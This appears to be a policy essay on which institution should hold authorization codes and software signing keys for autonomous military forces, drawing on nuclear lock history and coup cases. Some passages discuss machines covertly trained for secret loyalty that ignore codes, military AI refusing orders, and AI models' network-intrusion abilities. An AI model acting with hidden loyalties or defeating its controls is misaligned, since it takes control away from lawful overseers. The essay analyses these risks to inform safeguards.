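# Which institution should hold the authorization codes for autonomous military forces

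## Codes, signing keys and what their holder can do

Autonomous forces are armed machines that, once activated, can select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. An authorization code is a secret value that such a machine must receive before it will arm, move or fire. The custodian is the institution that keeps the codes and decides when to release them. The use of such codes comes from nuclear weapons, which the United States began to fit with coded locks in the 1960s.

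A country might keep 600 armed drones in hangars near its larger cities. Each drone's motors stay off until it receives a valid code by radio, and the defence ministry keeps the codes in a vault. The fleet stays on the ground until the ministry sends the code, even if the generals want it to fly. Once the ministry sends it, the fleet flies without any pilot having to agree. But if an engineer at the company that maintains the drones' software sends out a version without the lock, the ministry can no longer ground the fleet by withholding the codes.

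Parts of that imaginary fleet already exist. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) lists the Phalanx gun that defends ships, the Patriot air-defence system and Harpy-class loitering munitions, all of which can pick and engage targets under defined conditions. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Defense Department memo of January 2026 apparently dropped the requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As fewer people take part in each attack, more of the remaining control lies in the decision to activate the force. Nearly all public evidence about how that decision is controlled concerns nuclear arms, so applying it to drones is an inference.

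### The lock on the bomb

The United States invented the coded weapon lock largely because, around 1960, it kept nuclear bombs on the aircraft of NATO partners under the guard of a few American soldiers. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* quotes a report by Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, about a visit to a German airfield. The visitors found an armed aircraft ready for take-off with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and the only evidence of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to leave, and Harold Agnew, a physicist in the party, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

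On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (White House, 1962), which committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether their crews were American or allied. (Anderson places the order after the Cuban missile crisis, but the crisis came four months later.) The lock, called a permissive action link, is a coded switch inside the weapon that keeps it from arming without the right code.

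Wiesner's covering memorandum set out four aims for such a lock, in rising order of difficulty: to stop a lone psychotic, to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, to stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or in battle, and to make a seized weapon useless. He judged the last out of reach until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, gives a similar list and identifies allies as the original motive for the locks. Because a lock stops anyone without the code, the choice of who holds the code determines whom the lock guards against.

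Wiesner wrote that the numbers that unlock the weapons could be held "at any echelon of command", so the same lock can give control to a president or a lieutenant. If a distant headquarters holds the number, the crew cannot use the weapon without permission, but they also have to wait for the number to arrive. Wiesner called this a communication and management problem, simple or very complex depending on how high up the number is held. In an emergency, headquarters could pass the numbers to the American custodian in the field, making the weapons as ready as they were before the locks were fitted.

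American practice later settled on a rule called "authorization, environment, intent". A warhead can detonate only if the president or a lawful successor has authorized its use, its sensors have registered the right surroundings (zero gravity, for a missile warhead), and the officer in command has unambiguously ordered it. A code supplies only the authorization. For a drone, the environment condition might be that it is inside a permitted area.

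### From a shared code to a signature

A weapon that checks a plain code must contain something to compare it with, so anyone who opens the weapon may learn the code. Nuclear engineers met this problem early. A technician replacing a power supply might see the code, so the engineers could not put the same one in every weapon. They wanted the president to have a universal code from which a computer could derive the code for one bomb, but which nobody could work out from the bomb itself.

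Anderson gives a toy example of another weakness, in which a code shows that the sender knew a secret but does not protect the content of the order. A commander and a subordinate agree that every valid order is a three-digit number that leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. Even numbers mean "attack Russia" and odd numbers mean "attack China". An enemy who knows the scheme but not the secret remainder has one chance in 337 of forging an order. If he sees the valid order 012 and knows what it meant, he can add 337 to get 349, a valid order to attack China.

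Digital signatures deal with both problems. The signer has a pair of keys. The secret half, the signing key, makes signatures. The public half sits in every weapon and can check signatures but cannot make them, so a thief who takes a drone apart learns nothing that would let him command the others. A signed order works like this:

1. The custodian writes out the order in full: which drones, what area, from what hour until what hour, and a serial number.
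2. A computer runs the text through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into one number of fixed size. Change a single letter and the number comes out different.
3. The signing device combines that number with the signing key. The result is the signature.
4. The order and the signature travel together, over any channel, even one that the enemy can read.
5. The drone's processor computes the hash of the order it has received, uses the public key to recover the signer's hash from the signature, and compares the two. If they match, the serial number is new and the hour is right, the drone unlocks.

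RSA, a widely used signature method, works as follows with small numbers. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, the signing key is 7, and the order's hash is 2. The signer raises 2 to the seventh power, which gives 128, and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. The drone raises 29 to the third power (24,389), divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the order's hash. If somebody has altered the order so that its hash is 5, the match fails. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the signing key and forge orders. They calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then find 7 as the number whose product with 3 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 20. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor with today's computers.

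A software update goes through the same steps, with the program file in place of the order. The drone installs the file only if the signature is valid. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, extends the test to every action, which must belong to a mission that an authorized person signed.

A valid signature proves that somebody used the signing key, but not that the person acted lawfully or without coercion. The designers of seismic sensors for monitoring a nuclear test ban faced a similar problem, because a government could disown an embarrassing reading by claiming that the official with the key had defected and forged it. According to Anderson, they had the sensor generate its own key after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever had the key.

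### Whoever signs the software can remove the lock

In the imaginary fleet, the lock is an instruction in the drones' software that keeps the motors off unless the code check succeeds. The holder of the software signing key can sign a version without that instruction, and the drones will install it because the signature is genuine. Smaller changes would be harder to spot, such as accepting orders under an additional public key or exempting one squadron from the check. The custodian of the codes could keep sending them out each morning without knowing that some drones no longer needed them.

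The nuclear lock of 1962 had no software, so nobody could bypass it with an update. Later locks sit deep inside the weapon, alongside mechanisms that wreck the warhead if someone tampers with it. Drone builders could copy this by putting the code check in a separate chip that controls power to the motors and can't be reprogrammed by radio, but they would have to recall the fleet to fix a flaw in the chip. Or the drones could accept an update only if a second institution has also signed it, which is a simple case of dividing a key among several holders. Either way, builders have to make the choice early. Americans for Responsible Innovation says of military AI in general that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in the field.

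### Five jobs

"Holding the codes" covers five jobs, which can be divided among several institutions. Each job gives the institution that does it some combination of the powers to withhold, release, copy and replace a code.

| Job | What it involves | What it lets the holder do |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | Making codes and key pairs and loading them into the weapons | Copy them before anyone else has them |
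| Storing | Keeping the secrets safe | Withhold them by refusing access or destroying them; copy them if the vault allows |
| Releasing | Deciding when a code goes out or a key signs an order | Release or withhold |
| Revoking | Cancelling a code or key and making the weapons accept a new one | Replace, and so shut out every other holder |
| Auditing | Checking records, keys and software | None of the four directly; expose misuse by the others |

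Copying a key leaves no trace, so whoever generates one can secretly keep a duplicate and have everything the custodian has. A careless generator can also make good storage pointless. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear safety expert, claimed that Strategic Air Command, the air force command in charge of the Minuteman missiles, kept their codes at eight zeros until 1977. Bellovin (2004) replies in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair has confused permissive action links with a separate "use control" system. In either system, a code known to every crew would not have kept any of them out.

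An institution can store a signing key without being able to copy it, if the key is kept in a device that signs with it internally and never reveals it.

Revocation matters most during a crisis. American nuclear weapons were fitted with codes that crews could change in the field, so that a unit could relock its weapons after a false alarm. A drone out of radio contact cannot receive a revocation, which is a reason to make codes expire automatically. An official who can revoke keys can also abuse that power by canceling everyone's but his own, which would defeat the purpose of dividing the other four jobs.

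Auditing can fail even when it involves several checks. In 2007 an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six live nuclear missiles that everybody took for dummies. Five separate checks should have caught the mistake. Anderson describes how each one failed, from the crew who did not look through the glass portholes to the control centre where nobody compared the serial numbers. He concludes that people tend to slack off when they know that others will check. Auditing a drone's software is harder than inspecting a missile through a porthole. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a secure chip inside a drone could prove to outsiders which limits on its behaviour are in force. The paper labels this idea speculative and treats confirming that the chip really is part of the drone as a separate, difficult problem.

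### Who has been proposed as custodian

Published work on autonomous weapons addresses these jobs piecemeal, and no proposal seems to assign the codes to a named state institution. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a technical architecture for legal control of AI but treats the control of autonomous weapons as an unsolved problem.

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) comes closest to a scheme that specifies who holds the codes. Gubrud and Altmann wanted a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons and a way to show that a human had ordered each attack by a remotely controlled one. The operator and the commander would carry physical keys containing codes that identify them, and the weapon would not work without them. The state would keep the full record of each engagement, including video of the operator's hands. A recorder of open design,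 which they call a "glass box", would store a time stamp and a hash of that record, and inspectors from a treaty organization would collect the hashes. If the state later altered even one bit of its record, the record would no longer match the hash.

Gubrud and Altmann's proposal puts release with the chain of command and gives an international body part of the auditing. The treaty organization could detect that a government had lied about an attack, but it could not prevent the attack. Gubrud and Altmann proposed examining attacks after the fact because they thought that verifying the absence of an autonomous option in software was "virtually impossible". If so, software audits may also fail to find a missing lock. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) likewise proposes an outside auditor, an international consortium that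 could coordinate audits and certify systems, but does not address the codes.

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed a "codified key". The weapon builds this key from segments such as the target's identity, whether it is hostile, the time and the sensor readings, then checks it against a set of switching rules. One rule permits an attack planned in advance, another calls in a human operator, and another forbids the attack. If a key triggers two rules at once, the weapon registers a clash and waits for a new key. This system might prevent some mistakes, but it gives no institution control over the force because the weapon makes its own key.

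### Machines in place of soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, gives the main reason to care who holds the codes. It argues that even dictators depend on other people. A coup today needs soldiers who will cooperate, and plotters in mature democracies rarely find them, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. Machines that fully replace soldiers remove that need. If they obey one person, that person can attempt a coup alone. The machines don't have to make up the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

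Autonomous forces would remove the chance for a person to refuse, which has mattered outside coups too. In October 1962, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 mistook practice depth charges for an attack and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. The rules required three senior officers to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

The argument depends on machines far better than those of 2025, as Forethought acknowledges, and on armies deploying them widely. Present drones need people to fuel, arm and repair them, and those people can still refuse to work. A plotter with an obedient air fleet would also need tax collectors, police and power station staff to keep working. Forethought replies that AI could replace those workers as well, so strikes would lose their force. The strongest version of the danger therefore depends on automation across the whole economy as well as on weapons.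 A weaker version, in which a few hundred machines seize a capital while the garrison hesitates, requires much less of both.

Forethought describes four routes to a coup with military AI, and authorization codes protect against some better than others. If the command structure lets one leader order everything, a separate custodian could block those orders by withholding the codes. Machines that a developer has trained to be secretly loyal can defeat the codes if they are able to ignore them, and signing the software doesn't reveal such loyalties because a signature certifies only where the software came from. Hackers would attack the code system itself. The state's codes are useless against a private force built in secret, because the builder holds that force's keys.

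An alternative is to build the ability to refuse orders into the machine. Forethought proposes that military AI should sometimes refuse orders even when a leader insists that they are legal. *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues against this because a weapon that can refuse might refuse a lawful order, an unacceptable risk with weapons this capable. A code lock leaves the decision to refuse with people, in an institution that a constitution can name and a court can question.

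### Three tests for a custodian

Coup risk is the chance that the custodian, or someone who controls it, uses the forces to seize or keep power unlawfully. For example, a president who has lost an election tells the ministry that holds the codes to surround parliament with drones, and the ministry obeys. This would be an executive coup because the president already holds office.

Paralysis risk is the chance that a lawful and needed order fails because a code is withheld, lost or late. For example, an invader's first missile could destroy the vault holding the codes, leaving the fleet grounded as the invader crosses the border. From the late 1970s, American planners feared that a Soviet strike on the national leadership would leave the nuclear arsenal intact but unusable. Keeping copies of the codes in more places would reduce this risk, but it would also give a plotter more places to steal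 them from.

Accountability is the ability of voters, through elected or judicial bodies, to learn what a custodian did, and to correct or remove it. *Example: after a strike on the wrong village, a parliamentary committee reads the release log, finds the official who sent the code, and has him dismissed.*

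## Keys held by the armed services

Military units already keep the codes for American and Pakistani nuclear weapons, and a government that bought a drone fleet would probably leave the fleet's codes with its generals too. Officers have serious arguments for this arrangement.

### The officers' case

A general defending a border plans with all the forces he has. Suppose he counts on 200 drones to hold a valley while his tanks move elsewhere. If a ministry in the capital does not release the codes that morning, the valley is undefended and the tanks are in the wrong place. If the armed services hold the codes under one chain of command, the person who makes the plan also controls whether the drones fly.

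Officers also argue that they need the codes to act quickly. Stanley (2026), testifying for the Pentagon to the House Armed Services Committee, credited its AI and data systems with helping American forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in the war with Iran, and with cutting targeting times "from days into seconds". These are the department's own figures, and they describe how fast software helps to find and process targets. They don't show that a commander needs the codes in seconds, because headquarters can release them the night before a planned attack. A surprise attack is a harder case, because if missiles will hit the hangars in fifteen minutes, a custodian outside the service has only that long to answer the phone, understand what is happening and decide.

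The armed services are also better equipped to keep the codes available during an attack, because they already own bunkers, spare headquarters and protected radios. A court or civilian ministry would have to build its own or borrow them from the service it was meant to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal attacks, grants that autonomy has value where the enemy has cut communications. A drone that can fight without a radio link loses that advantage if it must wait for a code sent over one. The obvious fix is to keep the codes with the drone's unit.

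The last argument is legal. Officers study the law of war, and a court-martial can imprison an officer who carries out a plainly criminal order. American officers swear an oath to the Constitution, not to the president. These are good reasons to want trained officers somewhere in the process, but they do less for accountability than they seem to, because the armed forces usually run the military courts, and after a coup the plotters would control them.

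### How services hold codes now

At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, a unit called the codes flight handles the codes for the base's nuclear missiles. *The Code to Nuclear Security*, an Air Force article by Park, describes how the flight receives codes from US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of nuclear forces, and makes sure they go correctly into the missile silos and underground launch centres. Some of the codes are physical objects. Only the president can order a launch. It takes several codes, which have to pass checks in sequence between the launch centre and the silo, and a second launch centre has to confirm it. Every other crew on duty in the area can send an "inhibit code" to stop a launch that looks like a mistake.

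The military makes and stores the codes, and an elected civilian decides on release. No crew can start a launch alone, but any crew can use an inhibit code to try to stop one. If every drone squadron held a code that grounded the others, they could stop a rogue squadron, but a single traitor could also ground the whole fleet during an invasion. The arrangement guards against a rogue crew much better than against an unlawful order from the top, because crews have trained to treat a properly coded order as genuine.

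Pakistan gives its military a larger share of control over nuclear weapons. Its National Command Authority, a committee of ministers and military chiefs under the prime minister, decides on their use. General Pervez Musharraf's government announced the committee in February 2000, four months after he took power in a coup. The committee's secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, does most of the daily work, including planning, screening staff, managing the arsenal and running its own security force. Its heads have all been generals. Pakistani officials say that coded locks protect the weapons and that two or three people must act together to arm one, but outsiders can't check this.

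The division's record is good as far as outsiders know, with no reported theft or unauthorized use of a weapon. Its leadership has also been very stable. Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai ran it from its founding until the end of 2013, through many changes of prime minister. Such long tenure helps competence but hurts accountability, because the politicians who are supposed to supervise the division are replaced far more often than the general who runs it. In November 2025 Pakistan amended its constitution to put the army chief at the head of all the armed forces. Under the same amendment, the prime minister appoints the commander of a new National Strategic Command on the army chief's recommendation, and the commander must be an army officer.

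Pakistan's army took power in 1958, 1977 and 1999. In 1999, the plotters used ordinary infantry to seize the prime minister's house and the state television station. The country already had nuclear weapons, but they played no part because they are no use for holding a capital city. Drones, however, could surround a parliament. A quarter of a century of safe nuclear custody is therefore decent evidence that a service can keep codes from thieves, but very weak evidence that it would not use a drone fleet for a coup.

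### Armies and coups

The main objection to service custody is that soldiers often stage coups. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010. Military officers led most of the attempts, and about half succeeded. American politicians worried enough about military control to give the first atomic bombs to a civilian agency, which started a custody dispute that lasted from 1946 to 1967. Some rulers keep a second armed force, such as a presidential guard, so that the army can't act alone.

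Service custody also offers little protection against an executive coup. Forethought describes a scenario in which a head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. The builders train the robots to follow both the law and the leader without settling which takes priority. Officers holding the codes would face the same conflict. They can refuse an illegal order, but they would have to recognize it as illegal while their lawful superior tells them it is legal.

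In 1961, a military revolt came close to testing service custody in France. On the night of 21 April, paratroopers under four retired generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up French rule in Algeria. A French team was preparing a nuclear test at Reggane in the Sahara, more than 1,000 kilometres to the south, and exploded the device on 25 April, while the rebels still held Algiers. The revolt collapsed that night, and its leader, General Maurice Challe, gave himself up the next day.

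Those dates are firm, and so is the yield, which was under one kiloton, against about 70 for the first French test a year earlier. People still dispute why the test happened on that day. In one version, Paris hurried it to keep the device from the rebels, and the haste explains the low yield. In another, the team had already planned the test for about that date and the putsch changed little. Troops carried out exercises near the blast site afterwards, which suggests some advance planning but doesn't rule out a hurried final decision. Challe is also said to have asked for the bomb to be kept for him. That story rests on later recollections, and I would not put much weight on it. France had no operational bomb until 1964, so he could have used the device for little beyond bargaining.

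The documented part alone shows the danger that when a service splits, the officers nearest to a weapon may answer to either side, and the capital can't be sure which. A coded lock would have made the choice easier for Paris, which could have cancelled the codes and left the device in place, provided that nobody in Algiers could issue new ones.

The putsch failed largely because people refused to join it. De Gaulle broadcast an appeal on 23 April, telling soldiers not to obey the rebels. Conscripts heard him on transistor radios, and many ignored their officers or stayed in barracks. Loyal pilots flew transport aircraft to France, out of the rebels' reach. If Challe's staff had held the authorization codes for a drone fleet, the appeal would not have stopped the drones from flying.

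### Splitting the force among junior officers

In a 2025 appendix of possible rules, offered with "significant uncertainty", Forethought describes an arrangement in which lower-ranking officers would each command a small group of autonomous weapons. A general could use a large force only through them, and control would stay inside the service. The proposal is about who gives the orders, but applied to codes, it would mean that each officer holds the code for his own group and the general holds none.

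The protection depends on how many captains the general needs. If a coup needs half of the 600 drones in the earlier example, and 30 captains hold 20 drones each, the general needs 15 captains. If each captain has a 30 percent chance of going along and they decide independently, he will find at least 15 willing captains less than 2 percent of the time. If two officers hold 300 drones each instead, he needs only one of them, and with the same 30 percent chance for each officer, he has a 51 percent chance of finding one.

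The 30 percent figure is invented, and it is doubtful that the captains would decide independently. Officers talk to each other, and many wait to see who is winning. If a general has spent years promoting his friends, each captain might have a 90 percent chance of agreeing. He would then almost certainly find 15 willing captains among the 30, whereas a single officer holding all the codes would still refuse one time in ten. He may also need far fewer drones. If 60 drones based near the capital are enough to seize it, he needs only three captains.

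A general plotting a coup could also dismiss a captain who refuses and give the code to someone more willing. For the rule to work, issuing a replacement code has to take longer than a coup, or the power to issue it has to sit outside the general's command. But the same delay would ground a group whose captain had died in battle. Giving a deputy a second copy solves that problem, but it also gives the plotter another person to try to recruit.

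The bigger trouble is that armies buy autonomous weapons partly to need fewer people. According to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, a start-up called Vector won an award to build 5,000 drones after finishing fourth in one phase of a Pentagon contest. Those drones would need 250 captains if each commanded 20, or five if each commanded 1,000, and an army short of officers will be tempted to choose the latter. An officer with 1,000 machines can't watch them all. He sees a map and a summary prepared by software, and he may not notice that 60 of them have moved towards the capital. An officer with 5,000 could attempt a coup himself, without a general's order.

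Software can also undo this division of control, even if the captains' codes are never compromised. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the military's definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that selects targets and directs force as well as the machine that attacks. If one program steers all 30 groups, whoever controls it may be able to move them together once the captains have released them for an ordinary exercise. A limit on how many drones each officer controls therefore needs a matching limit on how many each program controls.

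Forethought's alternative for large groups accepts that they will act together and requires several people to approve their orders. Larger changes of objective would need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. This suits a swarm better but takes longer. Forethought also suggests, more speculatively, banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, and adding a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI behaving as intended. The ban would rule out the most obvious use in a coup, but Forethought warns of dangerous edge cases, and a plotter could try to pass off protesters as foreign invaders.

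### The American command

The United States has two separate efforts under way to build a headquarters for autonomous forces. On 21 April 2026, Southern Command, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean, announced its own Autonomous Warfare Command on the orders of its commander, General Francis Donovan (Military Times, *US Southern Command stands up autonomous unit*, 2026). Eight days later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that the Pentagon would "shortly announce" a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare, meaning a joint headquarters inside a larger command. When DefenseScoop (2026) asked whether Hegseth meant Donovan's unit, a Pentagon official referred it back to the testimony.

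Hegseth expanded the national plan on 30 September by announcing a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

As of early December 2026, the national command exists mainly as a project and has no commander. Under the timetable reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Until then, Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, run the project and report directly to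 Hegseth.

Neither the announcements nor the approved mission statement specifies who would release the drones for an attack, or whether they will need codes. The mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned forces, which sounds more like a supplier's job than a battlefield commander's. If the new command remains a supplier, regional commanders such as Donovan would presumably direct the drones in action while it maintained their software. But Hegseth has also promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Taken literally, that could put the people who sign the software and the people who order attacks under the same four-star officer, who could then remove any code requirement as well as supply the code.

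Congress could prevent this in the law that creates the command. A Senate committee proposed a four-star robotic warfare command in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*), and in late November the two chambers were still negotiating the annual defence bill. But West and Strasiser wrote that without legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Custody of any codes would then depend on a secretary's memo, which the next secretary could rewrite.

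## Keys held by an intelligence agency

A government that doesn't trust its generals with the authorization codes could give them to its cryptologic agency. Most large states have one, an intelligence agency that makes and protects the government's own codes and breaks other countries'. Such an agency employs mathematicians, runs secure vaults and vets its staff for years. It has no infantry to seize parliament. Its director doesn't plan battles, so he has no campaign to protect when a general asks for the codes, and no general decides whether he gets promoted.

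### The American code maker

In the United States, the National Security Agency does this work. It describes a central facility that generates electronic keys and certificates for customers around the world. *Nuclear Command and Control Information Assurance Material*, a glossary entry from NIST, the government's standards institute, takes its definition from an NSA policy. It covers material needed "to assure release of a nuclear weapon at the direction of the President" and to prevent unauthorized use. The agency therefore has to guard against both blocked orders and misuse.

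The journalist Marc Ambinder goes further in The Week's *Generating the nuclear codes and more*, writing that the NSA generates and distributes all the unlock and launch codes from a largely underground plant in Maryland, with a classified backup in the west. No official document seems to confirm that the NSA handles all of them. The Sandia laboratory, which designs the permissive action links, also led the work on the system that manages their codes and delivered it to two Defense Department customers, according to Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete*. The NSA also makes the daily codes, printed on a plastic card, that a president uses to prove his identity to the Pentagon, but it doesn't decide whether to launch anything.

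The NSA's skill in this field may go back to the first locks on nuclear weapons. Bellovin repeats a claim that Kennedy's 1962 order to install them led the agency to invent public-key cryptography, the mathematics behind digital signatures, but he warns that the history is not fully documented.

The American example supports the argument less well on independence, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. Since 2010 its director has also led Cyber Command, the military headquarters for attacks on networks. An NSA flyer (2019) lists enabling "Network Warfare, a military operation" among the agency's functions. A defense secretary who could rewrite the rules for the generals' codes could probably rewrite the NSA's too. Britain's code-making agency, GCHQ, is more separate from the military because it answers to the foreign secretary.

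### Stronger attackers

Skill matters more than it did a few years ago because AI systems have become good at breaking into networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

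AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the next month that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also took over Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial equipment that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. An attacker who succeeds six times in ten and loses nothing by failing would have a 94 percent chance of at least one success in three independent attempts.

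A clumsy attack on a defended network sets off alarms, so failure has consequences for the attacker. AISI's simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for tripping an alert, and they assumed that the attacker was already inside. AISI therefore declined to say whether the model could beat a well-defended system. It also did not test vaults that hold keys, so any lesson for a custodian is an inference.

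The results apply most directly to an institution that keeps its keys close to an ordinary office network, as a court or a small ministry might. An offline vault is a much harder target, and so is a signing device that never reveals its key. But an intruder who takes over the computer that feeds the device may be able to get a false order signed without the key. Stopping him takes people who read each order on a separate screen, watch the logs and replace suspect machines the same night, and a cryptologic agency already has such people.

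The custodian would also have to keep up with AI models' growing cyber capabilities. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the models it tested that spring exceeded the trend. AISI does not offer this as a forecast. If the rate did hold for two years, the tasks would become about 34 times longer, and a drone fleet should remain in service longer than that.

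Skilled agencies can also lose secrets. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge number of classified files from the NSA in 2013. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish the agency's hacking tools, and other attackers used one of them in the WannaCry outbreak that disrupted British hospitals in 2017. These losses show that the NSA's staff and systems can fail badly. They don't show that it would lose a signing key, because a key can be used without leaving the building and hacking tools can't.

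### What the code maker could do with a copy

A cryptologic agency's lack of combat units is a much weaker safeguard with drones than with nuclear weapons. A thief with nuclear codes still needs a missile crew or an aircraft. If the weapons are autonomous, an agency director who secretly copies the codes and the signing key gains a combat force. He would also need a channel to send it orders, but an agency that breaks into foreign military networks could probably find one.

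An intelligence agency might not need to copy the keys to obtain them later. In 2006 the American standards body approved a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. A year later two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that anyone who knew a secret number linking two of the generator's built-in constants could predict its output after seeing about 32 bytes of it. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept such a number, and the standards body withdrew the generator after Snowden's leaks. An agency that designed a similar generator for drone keys could work out the keys later, and an inspector would find no duplicates.

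Secrecy makes all of this harder to detect, because the agency can lawfully refuse to tell almost anyone how it makes keys. The head of government can also usually dismiss the agency's director, as President Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh from the NSA in April 2025, so a leader who wants the copy used can look for a director who will use it.

### August 1991

In August 1991 Vladimir Kryuchkov, chairman of the KGB, the security and intelligence service, led a coup in the nuclear-armed Soviet Union with Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister (National Security Archive, 2011). The coup began two days before President Mikhail Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty giving the Soviet republics more power.

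Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. His nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal for authorizing a launch, was in a guesthouse about 100 metres from where he was staying. Officers of the General Staff, the military's central headquarters, looked after it in shifts and took orders about it only from him. But the KGB guarded the gate and ran the telephone lines.

*Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates what the officers told prosecutors. At 16:32 on 18 August all their lines went dead except a radio telephone to the local exchange, where the operator blamed "a breakdown". General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the officer in charge that the lines were meant to be off and would stay off for a day. The next morning a KGB border guard turned away the relief shift. In Moscow the colonel responsible for the briefcase was told that a rock slide had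 cut the cable, and he reached his team only after a deputy chairman of the KGB allowed the call. That evening the team flew to Moscow in the president's plane and handed the General Staff a terminal with its memory erased.

The KGB did all this without holding the codes, though it had earlier had custody of nuclear warheads. A CIA (1963) informant described KGB troops guarding the nuclear depots and escorting warheads to army units in special railway cars. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) cites Western sources who say this custody ended in the late 1960s. If it had continued, Kryuchkov's agency would have controlled the warheads as well as the telephone lines.

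Most of the evidence indicates that the General Staff held the codes during those three days, but people who knew the system disagree about whether anyone could have fired the missiles. Yazov and General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, each had a briefcase. The colonel in Moscow testified that the whole system was disabled without the president's terminal. Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet expert on nuclear targeting, told American senators that September that the plotters could not have launched strategic missiles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991), he said a launch needed the president, the defence minister and the chief of staff together, except in retaliation.

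Valentin Stepankov, the Russian prosecutor who investigated the August 1991 coup attempt, concluded that the top generals of the army and the KGB had control of the nuclear weapons and didn't need the president's briefcase. Blair, in *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, likewise wrote that Defense Minister Yazov and Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, held the power to launch for three days, because the General Staff had direct access to the codes.

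The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* distinguishes the authorizing codes sent by the briefcases, which gave permission to launch, from the enabling codes held by the military, which made the missiles able to fire. This distinction may explain much of the disagreement. Pavlov was describing the procedure that officers had to follow, while Stepankov and Blair were describing what generals could do if they ignored it.

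Moiseyev's part is also unclear. He told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes and made all three briefcases useless, a claim that served his interests once the coup had failed. Tsypkin says that operators in Moscow switched off the two remaining briefcases, and counts Moiseyev among the coup's supporters. The Los Angeles Times article *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) had also called him a supporter, but the newspaper then issued a correction saying that nobody had established this. When Gorbachev made Moiseyev defence minister, he denied that Moiseyev had supported the coup.

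Time's *Where Was the Black Box?* repeated early reports that the plotters had the release codes for 76 hours, but those reports fit badly with the officers' testimony about an erased terminal. Tsypkin found no evidence that Vice President Gennady Yanaev, the plotters' figurehead, ever received a briefcase. Senator Sam Nunn discussed the affair with Gorbachev on 2 September and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

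Blair told the senators that the heads of the navy, the air force and the rocket forces had agreed among themselves to disobey any launch order from the plotters. He found it "unsettling" that so much had depended on three men. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995) reports that commanders were willing to deploy troops, but that the crowds around the Russian parliament and the prospect of bloodshed deterred Yazov from ordering an assault. If the KGB had held the codes for an autonomous force, Kryuchkov would not have needed any service chief or field commander to go along with him.

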